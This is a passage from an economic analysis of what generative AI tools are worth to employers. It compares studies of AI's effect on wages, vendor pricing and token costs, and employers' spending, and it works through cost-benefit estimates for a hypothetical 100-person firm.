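Even if the 6.7% figure were reliable, it would not show that employers had captured the gain, because the data don't cover output, prices or profits. Pay in an occupation can fall behind because AI lets more people do the work, because customers need less of it, or because other occupations are doing unusually well. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay rose 6.8% for hotel desk clerks and 9.7% for flight attendants, and AI seems unlikely to explain either increase. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the aftermath of the pandemic may have affected their results.

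### New hires in knowledge-intensive services

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) offers better evidence that pay in exposed jobs has fallen behind. The study covers only industries that rely on office work, such as information, finance and professional services, which excludes hotels and airlines. It measures exposure by the share of an occupation's tasks that language models could do or speed up, regardless of who has adopted AI.

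Researchers used official pay statistics to compare occupations within the same industry and year, allowing for how easily people could do each job from home. They estimated that greater exposure to AI lowered median hourly pay by 4.9% in 2025, measured as the difference between an occupation near the bottom of the exposure ranking (the 10th percentile) and one near the top (the 90th). Employment did not clearly change.

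They found larger effects in data from Revelio, a company that compiles online CVs and job advertisements. These data let them compare jobs at the same employer in the same year, which removes anything that affects all of a firm's staff, such as a bad year for sales. By 2026, advertised pay was 8.7% lower in the more exposed jobs, and pay for newly filled positions was 10.8% lower. Revelio partly estimates starting pay from other sources, so the fall in advertised pay, which firms state themselves, is a useful check. The education, experience, sex and race of new recruits explained little of the fall.

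Starting pay for junior staff was 7.5% lower by 2026, compared with 3.2% lower for mid-level staff, and there was no clear effect for senior staff. The drop was at least as large for older people in junior posts as for young ones. Starting pay fell more at firms with over 250 employees than at small ones, and more in information and finance than in professional services.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the official statistics, Azar and colleagues weighted occupations to make exposed and less exposed ones more alike, and found an average effect of 4.6% since 2023. The estimate fell to about 1.3% without those weights and rose to nearly 7% with a different weighting method. When they used Anthropic's measure of actual AI use with the Revelio data, the effect per point of exposure was less than a third as large, though still negative.

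Azar and colleagues also found that people in exposed jobs had become less likely to leave. The share who moved straight to another job in a year fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29% of its level before ChatGPT. The share who left and stayed out of work did not clearly rise. Fewer people found something better, as one would expect if outside options had worsened.

They also estimated how strongly pay affects whether people leave their jobs. Before ChatGPT, higher pay did a lot to keep staff in the most exposed jobs, but afterwards it did much less. In the formula for monopsony power, e is the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when it raises pay by 1%. For the most exposed fifth of jobs, their estimates imply that e fell from about 10.3 to 5.9. An hour of work would then be worth 17% more to the employer than its pay, up from 10%. If the value of that hour stayed the same, pay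 would fall from $50 to about $46.90.

Azar and colleagues call this an illustrative calibration, since it assumes that employers set pay exactly as the monopsony model predicts. They also note that workers could have become less mobile without employers independently gaining power, for example because firms wanted fewer people for exposed tasks. Firms in some industries had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Comparing jobs within the same firm removes much of that problem, but a firm could still have cut back on programmers more than on accountants for reasons unrelated to AI.

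Workers who listed AI skills on their profiles had starting pay 8% to 9% higher than others in the same kind of job at the same firm and location. But starting pay was lower where a larger share of workers listed such skills. This fits the idea that a general skill raises pay only while it is scarce, although people with better-paid jobs may also be more likely to list their AI skills.

### When experience matters

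In a February 2026 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Scott Davis reported no link between AI exposure and pay growth across 205 occupations since autumn 2022. Before adjusting for inflation, average weekly pay had grown 8.5% in the tenth of industries most exposed to AI and 7.5% nationally. In computer systems design it had grown 16.7%, although employment there had fallen 5%.

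Average pay in an industry can rise without anyone getting a raise. If the example firm employs 50 juniors at $60,000 and 50 seniors at $140,000, and does not replace ten juniors who leave, its average pay rises from $100,000 to about $104,400. Young people account for much of the fall in employment in jobs exposed to AI, so some of the growth in average pay in computer systems design may be due to a smaller share of junior workers.

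The results behind Davis's average of zero also differ between occupations. He calculated each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds entry-level pay. The median premium was 40%, but premiums were below 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket agents and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts.

Davis then estimated how pay growth differed when AI exposure was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations. Pay growth was 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations with no experience premium, 0.05 points lower at the median premium (too little to distinguish from zero), and about 0.2 points higher in occupations where experience counts most. Davis suggests that AI can replace what people learn from textbooks but not what they learn on the job, so it can substitute for beginners while helping experienced workers. This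 broadly agrees with the finding that juniors lost most in Revelio's data.

The effects Davis found for AI exposure are small compared with Apollo's numbers. Average pay growth across the 205 occupations was 2.2 percentage points above its pre-pandemic trend, about eight times the largest of those effects.

### Why the results differ

The Danish study compares AI users with non-users in the same occupation, while the American studies compare occupations. Suppose everyone in an occupation earns $80,000 and half of them start using AI. If AI then lowers everyone's pay to $76,000, the Danish method shows no effect and the American method shows a fall of 5%. If AI instead raises users' pay to $84,000 and lowers non-users' pay to $76,000, the Danish method shows a gain of about 10% and the American method shows no effect.

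Comparing users with non-users would also miss a raise that spreads across a whole occupation. Such a raise could spread quickly if a firm pays everyone in a job on the same scale, or if rival firms bid for all analysts because any of them could learn the tool. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such effects and found none. The 11 occupations they studied accounted for a steady 20% of all earnings in Denmark before and after ChatGPT's release, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

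| Study | Who it compares | Whose pay | Data end | Result for pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation, Denmark | All staff | December 2024 | No effect, with more than 2% ruled out |
| Edlich and Slok | 11 exposed occupations and 310 others, US | All staff | 2025 | 6.7% lower, or under 2% with other cutoffs |
| Azar and colleagues, official statistics | More and less exposed jobs in the same industry, US | All staff | 2025 | 4.9% lower |
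| Azar and colleagues, Revelio | More and less exposed jobs at the same firm, US | New hires | June 2026 | 10.8% lower |
| Davis | More and less exposed occupations, US | All staff | Not stated | No effect on average |

In the Revelio data, the fall in starting pay grew over time and was largest in 2026, after the Danish records end. The Danish workers were also using the chatbots of 2024, and the typical user used one only every third or fourth day. The Danish result of zero is therefore a poor forecast for firms whose staff now hand whole tasks to agents.

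New recruits' pay changes first, because an employer can quickly advertise a job at a lower rate but rarely cuts the pay of someone already in post. The Danish tax records cover mostly people who had their jobs before ChatGPT, and collective agreements cover 81% of Danish workers, although many of them negotiate part of their pay individually. Both facts would delay a fall in pay much more than a raise, so the absence of raises for Danish AI users is more informative than the absence of cuts.

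Each American study also measures exposure differently, which changes who counts as exposed. In Anthropic's index, computer programmers score 0.75, but software developers score 0.29, accountants 0.35 and lawyers 0.17. Apollo's comparison uses a cutoff of 0.5, so it puts software developers, accountants and lawyers in the less exposed group with cashiers, and it can't show how AI is affecting lawyers' pay.

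But the choice of measure doesn't fully explain why the results differ. According to Edlich and Slok, the two measures that Davis and Azar and colleagues used have a correlation of 0.85, so they rank occupations in much the same way. Yet Davis found no effect on average, while Azar and colleagues found a clear one. Davis compared occupations across the whole economy. Azar and colleagues looked only at office industries, compared jobs within the same industry or firm, and adjusted for remote work. Their comparison is more careful, but it answers a narrower question, and its estimate for all staff ranges from about 1% to 7% depending on the weighting.

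### Flat pay and the employer's gain

For the first two years after ChatGPT's release, Danish evidence supports the assumption in the salary-based estimate that pay holds steady, while American evidence suggests that pay in jobs exposed to AI was more likely to fall than to rise. An employer estimating a tool's value over the next year can reasonably leave out raises for existing staff.

Pay can stay flat even if the employer gains nothing from the time saved. The example firm has a payroll of $10 million a year, so if every worker saves 2.8% of their time, the hours saved cost the firm $280,000 in pay. How much of that the firm gains depends on how it uses those hours and whether clients ask for lower fees, but payroll stays at $10 million either way. Workers may also benefit in ways that do not appear in tax records. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some may accept unchanged pay because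 chatbots make their work easier or more interesting.

A fall in pay does not prove that the employer gained either. Suppose total pay at the firm falls by 5%, saving $500,000, but clients who know the work has become cheaper negotiate 5% off their $12 million of fees. The firm loses $600,000 in revenue and ends up $100,000 worse off.

Lower pay across an occupation also differs from a return on buying AI, because the market sets the lower rate for every employer. If the example firm replaces 13% of its staff in a year, and new recruits cost 10.8% less than they otherwise would, it saves about $140,000 in the first full year and more as it replaces more staff, whether or not it has bought an AI tool. Adding this saving to the value of its subscription would overstate what the firm gains from the tool.

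To find out whether employers gained, researchers need both the accounts of firms that use AI and their workers' pay records. Humlum and Vestergaard had the pay records, but their data on firms' revenue ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Once later data are available, researchers could compare the same 7,000 workplaces to see whether those that encouraged chatbots went on to sell more per worker than those that did not.

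## What the AI tool costs

An employer that sells every saved hour, keeps its prices and gives no raises still has to pay for the tool. At the end of 2025, assistants such as Copilot cost $20 to $40 a month per user. At $30 a month, the example firm would pay $36,000 a year for its 100 workers, which is small compared with the $800,000 worth of hours that a faster drafting tool saves. A firm that lets its staff run AI agents all day can easily pay more than the saved hours are worth.

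### Between the buyer's gain and the vendor's costs

A buyer will pay at most what it gains. Suppose the example firm expects to gain $500,000 a year, or $5,000 per worker, from the hours it saves. A vendor with no rivals could charge almost that much. Suppose a second vendor then offers a slightly weaker tool, worth $4,500 per worker, for $300 per worker. The firm would gain $4,200 per worker from the weaker tool, so the first vendor can charge no more than $800. The first vendor's price depends on how much better its tool is than the next best one, and hardly at all on what the workers earn.

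Appenzeller and Li expect vendors to undercut each other as their tools become more alike, until the price nears the cost of supplying one more user. For ordinary software that cost is close to zero, but an AI vendor needs computing power for every answer. It usually measures this work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Token prices have fallen in 2026 while rents for the chips that run AI models have risen (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*; earlier Axios reporting). Vendors must therefore be getting more tokens out of each chip, earning less on each token, or both. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* supports the first explanation, estimating that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the raw computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

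### Flat fees, charges by use and charges per result

How a vendor charges determines who loses money when things don't go as planned. Suppose a support desk receives 10,000 questions a month, and each one costs $5 of an agent's time. An AI system can resolve 60% of them, which saves $30,000 of agents' time a month. The vendor could charge a flat $3,000 a month, charge for the computing used (normally 30 cents per question), or charge 50 cents for each question resolved. If everything goes as expected, the bill is $3,000 a month under all three.

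| What happens | Staff time saved | Flat fee | Charge by use | Charge per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | $30,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| The system resolves only 30% | $15,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Each answer needs twice the computing | $30,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Twice as many questions arrive | $60,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

With a flat fee, the vendor covers the extra cost of heavy use, but the buyer pays full price even for workers who rarely or never use the tool. If the example firm bought 100 licences and only 17 people used them, the share at the median service firm in the New York Fed's survey, it would pay about $2,100 a year per actual user.

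Charging by use removes the waste on idle licences, but the buyer also pays for failed attempts. The person who decides how much to use the tool is rarely the one who pays for it. An employer wants a developer to stop when another dollar of tokens brings in less than a dollar, but the developer has no reason to stop there. Gartner (2026), a firm that advises companies on technology, observes that developers tend to choose speed and convenience over cost.

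A charge per result gives the buyer the most protection when the system fails. It is also the easiest price for a vendor to base on workers' pay, because both sides know what it costs to have a person answer a question. If the vendor's running costs halve, a buyer paying 50 cents per resolved question gets none of that saving until the contract comes up for renewal. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as a result, since the vendor may record a question as resolved when the customer gave up and closed the chat window.

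Makers of coding tools moved towards charging by use in early 2026, according to LeadDev's *Your AI-coding budget just got a lot more complicated* (2026). GitHub Copilot tightened its limits and moved towards token-based credits. OpenAI replaced flat subscriptions for its Codex coding tool with token prices in its business plans, and Cursor and Windsurf introduced monthly credits or quotas. Flat fees had become expensive to offer because agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Internal documents suggested that the cost of serving Copilot customers had nearly doubled between January and April. Some employers had encouraged heavy use, and some, including Meta, ranked staff by how much AI they used.

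### What employers pay

The best figures on total spending come from Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software to American businesses and can see their spending. Its customers are not a random sample of employers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, less than the price of one ordinary subscription. The heaviest spenders paid hundreds of times as much.

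| Firms on Ramp, October 2026 | Spending per employee per month | Yearly bill for 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $16.32 | $19,600 |
| Top 10% | $801 | $961,000 |
| Top 1% | $10,200 | $12.2 million |

At the top 1% rate, the example firm's AI bill would exceed its $10 million payroll. Most of these firms are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital, and some of the money probably pays for AI in the products they sell rather than tools for staff. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, possibly because companies were adding chatbots.

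Developers' bills vary in the same way. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams and their AI costs, found that the median user's bill at a typical customer rose from about $5 a month in August 2025 to $81 in May 2026. Across all users that May, the average bill was $248, about three and a half times the median for the same group, and one user in a hundred cost $2,452 or more. A manager who budgeted for 100 developers at the median would set aside roughly $85,000 a year, but at the average they would cost about $298,000.

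The heaviest users may not bring in enough to justify their bills. Jellyfish compared 324 companies by how many tokens their developers used in Cursor. Among light users, the first 0.7 million tokens were associated with almost 11 merged pull requests per million. Beyond that, each extra million was associated with fewer than one more, and in one range with a drop in pull requests. Jellyfish calculates that heavy use becomes profitable once a merged pull request brings in about $69. The companies chose how much to spend, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if one company doubled its budget. It also leaves out prototypes and other work that never becomes a pull request. Still, a tool's average return can be misleading, because the early tokens can be very profitable while the latest ones lose money.

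### Why bills rise while AI gets cheaper

Over the same period, the price of an answer of a given quality fell sharply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

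The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at 66% a quarter, and the fall slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that vendors can briefly charge a premium for being first, until competition and better technology bring the price down. The 13-fold figure is an average of widely varying rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye also warn that tests are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

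Bills can rise anyway, because a bill is the price of a token times the number of tokens, and employers did not keep buying the same work. Appenzeller and Li's example of a heavy user in 2025 shows how this happens. A developer sends Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 model 100,000 tokens of code with each request and gets 10,000 tokens back. At $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, a request costs $2.25. With three requests an hour, seven hours a day and 200 days a year, the bill is about $9,500. (They round it to $10,000, more than a junior developer costs in many countries.)

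Jellyfish reports that by mid-2026 newer Opus models cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, which would cut the bill for the same requests to $3,150. If the developer now uses an agent that calls the model once a minute, it makes 84,000 calls a year. Each call costs about 30 cents, excluding the cost of first storing the code, because vendors charge only a tenth of the reading price for text that the model has recently stored. The annual bill is then $25,200. Compared with the original requests at the older prices, the cost per call is 87% lower, but the bill is nearly three times as high.

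In Jellyfish's data, rereading stored code accounts for 96% of the tokens that agents use, and the code that the model writes accounts for 0.4%. Loading and rereading code make up about 83% of the cost. Costs can also rise while the advertised price stays the same. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same price per token as Opus 4.6 but divided text into more tokens, which raised weekly costs by about 15% for heavy users and 21% for light ones.

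Employers also tend to move to better models as they appear. Ramp's customers spent 69.5% of their money on the most advanced models in October, slightly more than in September. An employer gets the full 13-fold saving only if it sticks with last year's quality. That may suit a support desk, where a cheap model can answer routine questions, better than an engineering team that wants the agent least likely to break its code.

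More recently, falling prices have nearly cancelled out rising use. The effective price firms pay for tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). In Kharazian's October data, the price fell another 21% in a month while spending rose 1.65%. If those two figures cover the same purchases, firms bought almost 30% more tokens for nearly the same money.

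### Will AI cost more than the developer?

In June 2026, Gartner forecast that the cost of AI coding tools would overtake the average developer's salary by 2028. It expects light users to become heavy ones, and vendors to raise prices to pay for data centres and turn a profit. Gartner did not state in its announcement which salary it used or how much spending it expects.

The average developer in Jellyfish's data would have to spend about 50 times as much on AI to reach $12,500 a month, Jellyfish's figure for a junior American developer's pay. Bills at its typical customer rose 16-fold in under a year, and the single heaviest user briefly spent more than $12,500 a month in spring 2026, but growth has since slowed. At October's rate of 1.65% a month, spending would be only about 50% higher by the end of 2028. Token prices have also been falling, contrary to Gartner's expectation. The forecast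 may come true at the top 1% of firms, which already spend $122,000 a year per employee, but it looks unlikely for the average developer.

Tunguz forecasts three scenarios for heavy spenders, in which the yearly AI bill per engineer reaches between $106,000 and $596,000 by 2029, or 41% to 230% of a senior engineer's full cost. The highest scenario assumes that other firms come to spend as much on AI, relative to pay, as Anthropic spends on computing. But Anthropic uses its computing to train models and serve customers as well as to help its staff, so its ratio is a poor guide for an employer that only buys tools.

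An employer could rationally pay as much for an AI tool as for the worker who uses it. By the salary-based estimate, a tool at that price breaks even when it doubles the worker's output. Few measured speed-ups come close to that for a whole job, so an employer that spends this much needs evidence that its workers finish more work.

### Costs that are not on the vendor's bill

Staff need time to learn the tool. If the example firm gives each worker one day of training, the 800 hours cost $40,000, more than a year of subscriptions at $360 each. Writing instructions for the tool also takes time. Jellyfish found that developers who put the most effort into files that explain their project to the AI merged 2.3 more pull requests a week, while those who put in a little merged 0.7 more. This may be because better developers write better instructions, but the time spent writing them is still part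 of the tool's cost.

An employer that pays for AI agents is usually also paying people to direct them. Companies use fewer tokens at weekends, and Sunday's share of the weekly total fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work in office hours. The time colleagues spend checking the work is a further cost, unless the firm has already subtracted it from the time saved.

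Work from better models still needs correction. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The cost of errors is the number of extra mistakes times the cost of fixing each one. If the example firm sends out 10,000 documents a year and AI raises the share with a serious mistake from 1% to 1.2%, that adds 20 mistakes. At $2,000 each for corrections and refunds, they cost $40,000.

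Security takes staff time too, because someone has to decide which client files the tool may open, manage accounts and watch for leaks. Firms that pay by use also need someone to set spending limits and decide which jobs can go to a cheaper model, as Gartner recommends. The table adds up the first year's costs, using modest, made-up amounts.

| Cost at the example firm | First year |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions, 100 workers at $360 | $36,000 |
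| One day of training each | $40,000 |
| A quarter of one post for security and accounts | $25,000 |
| Extra mistakes | $40,000 |
| Total | $141,000 |

The subscription is about a quarter of the total cost. If the firm turned all $800,000 of saved hours into money, it would keep $659,000 after costs. If it could use only a quarter of those hours, it would gain $200,000 and keep $59,000. In that case, the costs that the vendor does not bill would take more than half of the gain.

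### How much of the value vendors keep

Vendors of successful inventions have usually kept very little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) compared productivity growth with profits in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations as profit beyond the normal return on their investment. Most of the rest went to consumers, as rivals copied the new products and prices fell.

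Some of the same conditions apply to AI. Token prices are falling quickly, cheap models with downloadable weights compete with the best ones, and new vendors are taking customers. In October, the share of Ramp's customers that paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%, compared with 44.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI. Firms can often switch models within the same coding tool.

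Nordhaus's average covers every kind of innovation over half a century, though, and a few companies may keep a much larger share for a while. Only a handful of vendors make the most advanced models, and employers are still paying extra for them. A firm that has written instructions for one vendor's system, trained its staff on it and connected its files to it will find it harder to leave. Prices could rise if vendors are now selling below cost to win customers.

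The 2.2% also counts only profit, while an employer pays the full price, which includes the vendor's costs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its customers eventually have to cover such costs. If a vendor charged the example firm $96,000, or 12% of an $800,000 gain, and spent $78,400 of that on computing, staff and sales, its profit would be $17,600, or 2.2% of the gain. That would match the historical pattern, but the firm would pay more than five times the vendor's profit.

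Consumers gained the most in Nordhaus's data, so his result doesn't mean that employers will keep the other 98%. An employer that buys AI may also have to pass much of its gain on to its own customers.

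## Three worked estimates from start to finish

The steps between a faster task and an employer's profit multiply together, and the costs come off at the end:

employer's gain = payroll × time saved on the task × share of hours the tool touches × share of staff who use it × share of saved hours that become useful output × (value of a useful hour ÷ its cost) − cost of the tool − raises − price cuts

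The example firm pays its 100 workers $10 million a year, or $50 an hour each, and receives $12 million a year from its clients. Its tool makes people 25% faster at a task, so the task takes 20% less time. The simple estimate of the gain is 25% of pay, or $2.5 million a year. The table applies the same tool to three situations. Every percentage and price in the table is an assumption, and the other figures are calculated.

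| | Case A: ordinary office work | Case B: backlog and high fees | Case C: as A, with usage charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the task | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of hours the tool touches | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Share of staff who use it | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Time saved across the firm | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| What those hours cost | $600,000 | $1,600,000 | $600,000 |
| Share that becomes useful output | 60% | 100% | 60% |
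| Value of a useful hour | $50 | $150 | $50 |
| Gain before costs | $360,000 | $4,800,000 | $360,000 |
| Cost of the tool | $100,000 | not deducted | $800,000 |
| Higher pay | $36,000 | not deducted | not deducted |
| Lower prices | $120,000 | not deducted | not deducted |
| Result | $104,000 | $4,800,000 | −$440,000 |

### Case A: ordinary office work

The employer keeps $104,000, which is about 1% of payroll and 4% of the simple $2.5 million estimate. The largest reduction, $1.2 million, comes from the 60% of the working week in which the tool doesn't help. Counting time saved instead of the speed-up removes $500,000, excluding staff who don't use the tool removes $200,000, and excluding saved hours that produce no gain removes $240,000. The cost of the tool, raises and price cuts account for the other $256,000 of the reduction.

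The 40% is somewhat high. In *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026), a survey of freelance knowledge workers, about 70% said they used AI for between a quarter and three quarters of their work time, but freelancers choose their own tools and tasks. Software developers are among the employees who use AI most, but the median developer in a Google Cloud survey cited in *Knowledge Activation* (2026) spent two hours a day working with it.

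Under the first three assumptions, the firm saves 6% of its hours. That is close to the 5.7% saved in a British trial of Microsoft Copilot, where 20,000 civil servants saved as much time as 1,130 people work in a year, according to the UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026). The 6% is nearly twice the 3.2% that Americans in business and financial jobs reported saving in early 2026.

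The 60% share has the least evidence behind it. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) asked Korean workers how AI had changed the time they spent on tasks and the amount they produced. Among users, the correlation between time saved and extra output was almost zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly take the saved time as leisure on the job. But the correlation could also be low because people guessed badly, or because some did the same work in less time while others did more work in the same time. So the survey is a poor reason to set the share at zero, but it doesn't support 60% either.

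The deductions are based on evidence about costs, pay and prices. The $100,000 is roughly what the tool costs each year after the first, once staff are trained. The $36,000 is 10% of the gain, the middle of the 5% to 15% range implied by studies of rent sharing. The $120,000 is a third of the gain and equals a 1% cut in the firm's fees. That cut is small compared with the 14% KPMG got off its audit, yet a cut of 1.9% would leave the employer with none of the gain.

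A well-known commercial estimate by the research firm Forrester (2025), commissioned by Microsoft, uses some of the same steps for an imaginary company of 25,000 people buying Copilot. Users save nine hours a month, each hour costs $38, and Forrester counts half of the saved time as recaptured. This gives $2,052 a year per user, compared with $4,800 per user in Case A before costs. The 50% share is Forrester's standard assumption, and nobody measured it at the companies in the study.

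Over three years, Forrester puts the benefits at $36.8 million and the costs at $17.1 million. Only about half of the benefits come from saved time. Most of the rest is profit on extra sales, and Forrester subtracts nothing for raises or for clients who ask for lower fees. Its model covers costs more thoroughly than most. Licences are a third of the total, and training costs more than licences. By the third year the total cost is about $880 per user, which makes $1,000 per worker in Case A look reasonable for a tool with a flat fee.

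### Case B: a backlog and high fees

Suppose the firm is a specialist consultancy with a long waiting list, and it sells an hour of work for three times what the hour costs. The tool can be used in 80% of working hours, everyone uses it, and the firm sells every saved hour. The 32,000 saved hours sell for $150 each and bring in $4.8 million. That is 48% of payroll, so the simple estimate is too low by almost half.

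The firm would still keep $2.62 million if it paid $100,000 for the tool and gave 10% of the gain to staff and a third to clients, as in Case A.

This estimate depends on fragile assumptions. One is that workers use AI for 80% of their work, but few people use it that much. Among the freelancers, 11% used it for more than three quarters of their time. If workers use AI for 40% of their hours, the gain falls to $2.4 million. Another assumption is that the waiting list lasts. If it holds only 16,000 hours of work, the firm earns $2.4 million from clearing it and then has spare hours.

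The $4.8 million also depends on fixed fees. If existing clients pay by the hour, their bills shrink by the same 32,000 hours, and selling those hours to new clients only restores the original revenue.

### Case C: the same office with usage charges

In Case C, the firm's staff use the tool as they do in Case A, but the vendor charges for computing and the bill averages $8,000 a worker. The firm spends $800,000 to gain $360,000, so it loses $440,000. If it also gave the same raises and price cuts as in Case A, it would lose $596,000.

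Some firms already pay nearly as much as the $667 a month in Case C. In Ramp's *2026 Summer Business Spending Report* (2026), the top 10% of firms spent $650 a month per employee. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, more than twice the Case C bill, after one of its executives said AI was not bringing clear productivity gains for its cost.

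A firm that spends eight times as much may also save more time. To cover an $800,000 bill, the example firm would have to save 13.3% of its hours instead of 6%, with 60% of the saved hours still becoming useful output. That is possible if agents take over whole tasks, but unlikely if staff use an expensive agent for drafting that a $30 subscription already handled.

After raises and price cuts, Case A breaks even if AI costs about $2,040 a worker. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee in 2026, including training and IT support. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend an average of $3,470, and at that price a firm with Case A's savings would lose $143,000. But more than half of the firms expected to spend $200 or less, so a few heavy spenders account for most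 of the average, and they may well save more time than the office in Case A.

Usage charges can also change within months. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* records a 41% fall in token prices between March and September 2026. If the example firm's bill fell by the same percentage, the $8,000 would drop to about $4,720 for the same use, and the loss in Case C would shrink from $440,000 to $112,000.

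### Which inputs move the answer most

The table below changes one input of Case A at a time. Raises stay at 10% of the gain and price cuts at a third of it, except in the rows that vary them. The ranges are judgements, based on published findings where they exist.

| Input | Case A | Range tried | What the employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the tool per worker | $1,000 | $8,000 to $360 | −$596,000 to $168,000 |
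| Value of a useful hour | $50 | $25 to $150 | $2,000 to $512,000 |
| Saved hours that become useful output | 60% | 0% to 100% | −$100,000 to $240,000 |
| Share of the gain lost to lower prices | 33% | 80% to 0% | −$64,000 to $224,000 |
| Share of hours the tool touches | 40% | 25% to 75% | $27,500 to $282,500 |
| Share of staff who use it | 75% | 40% to 90% | $8,800 to $144,800 |
| Share of the gain paid out in raises | 10% | 29% to 0% | $35,600 to $140,000 |
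| Time saved on the task | 20% | 13% to 23% | $32,600 to $134,600 |

The speed-up is the only factor in the simple estimate, but varying it across its plausible range changes the result the least, because researchers have studied it so much that the range is narrow. The formula multiplies the time saved, the share of hours affected, the share of staff and the value of an hour, so a 10% change in any one of them changes what the employer keeps by about $20,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts gains at 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces, which means 13% to 23% less time.

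Published evidence also narrows the range for raises. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an effect larger than 2% on the earnings of chatbot users in Denmark. But even a 2% raise for the 75 users at the example firm would cost $150,000, more than the employer keeps in Case A.

The other inputs differ too much between firms for any study to supply them. The firm can find the share of staff who use the tool in its licence records, and the share of hours from a week of time diaries. The value of an hour depends on the firm's order book, and the fall in prices depends on its contracts and what its rivals are offering. The share of saved hours that become useful output is the hardest to measure, because the firm needs staff without the tool to compare against. The comparison is worth making because Case A breaks even when 29% of saved hours become useful output, and a manager who has only asked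 people how much time they save cannot tell whether the firm is above or below that figure.

A firm also has to measure its own usage charges. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, matched the token use of 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, with their commits over five weeks. An engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Role, team, output and past work together explained 38% of the variation in spending between engineers.

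So a firm cannot forecast its bill from a job title or treat a large bill as proof of a large gain. Commits leave out much of what the engineers used agents for, including research and planning, so the study does not show that the extra tokens were wasted. The example firm would learn more about Case C from a month's trial with a spending limit than from any published average.

### Checking someone else's estimate

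The checks below run from the quickest to the slowest, and an estimate that fails one of the first few rarely deserves the rest.

1. Divide the money by the hours. The answer should be close to what an hour of the staff's time costs. The UK government reports £5.2 billion of potential productivity gains in the civil service and equates it to 5.2 million working hours. That is £1,000 an hour, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. At £30 an hour, £5.2 billion would pay for about 173 million hours.

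2. Find out what the percentage measures. It may be a speed-up or a time saving, and it may apply to one task or to the whole week. If an estimate multiplies a result from a drafting or coding exercise by an entire payroll, its author has skipped the step that cost the firm in Case A $1.2 million.

3. Ask whose time it was. A figure for "users" that turns into a figure for "staff" a few lines later is a bad sign. *Knowledge Activation* describes a survey in which 40 active users of an AI plugin saved an average of 2.6 hours a week, then multiplies this by all 238 installations, which makes the total six times as large. The paper at least warns readers that nobody has verified the step. Many sales presentations leave the warning out.

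4. Look for the saved hours in the accounts. British public bodies have useful terms for this. The College of Policing's *Appendix* on types of benefit separates cash-releasing savings, such as a smaller budget, from time savings that can be given a value but release no cash. An NHS estimate of £15.3 billion in benefits from new technology consists mostly of staff time, and the health service treats all of its productivity savings as non-cash-releasing. Words such as "capacity" and "equivalent to 50 staff", with no change in sales, payroll or outside bills, mean that the author has stopped at this step.

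5. Add up the full cost. Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* reports a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that many savings estimates do not properly account for the cost of AI over its lifetime. A cost line that contains only licences is one sign. Another is a bill that stays flat while use of the tool grows.

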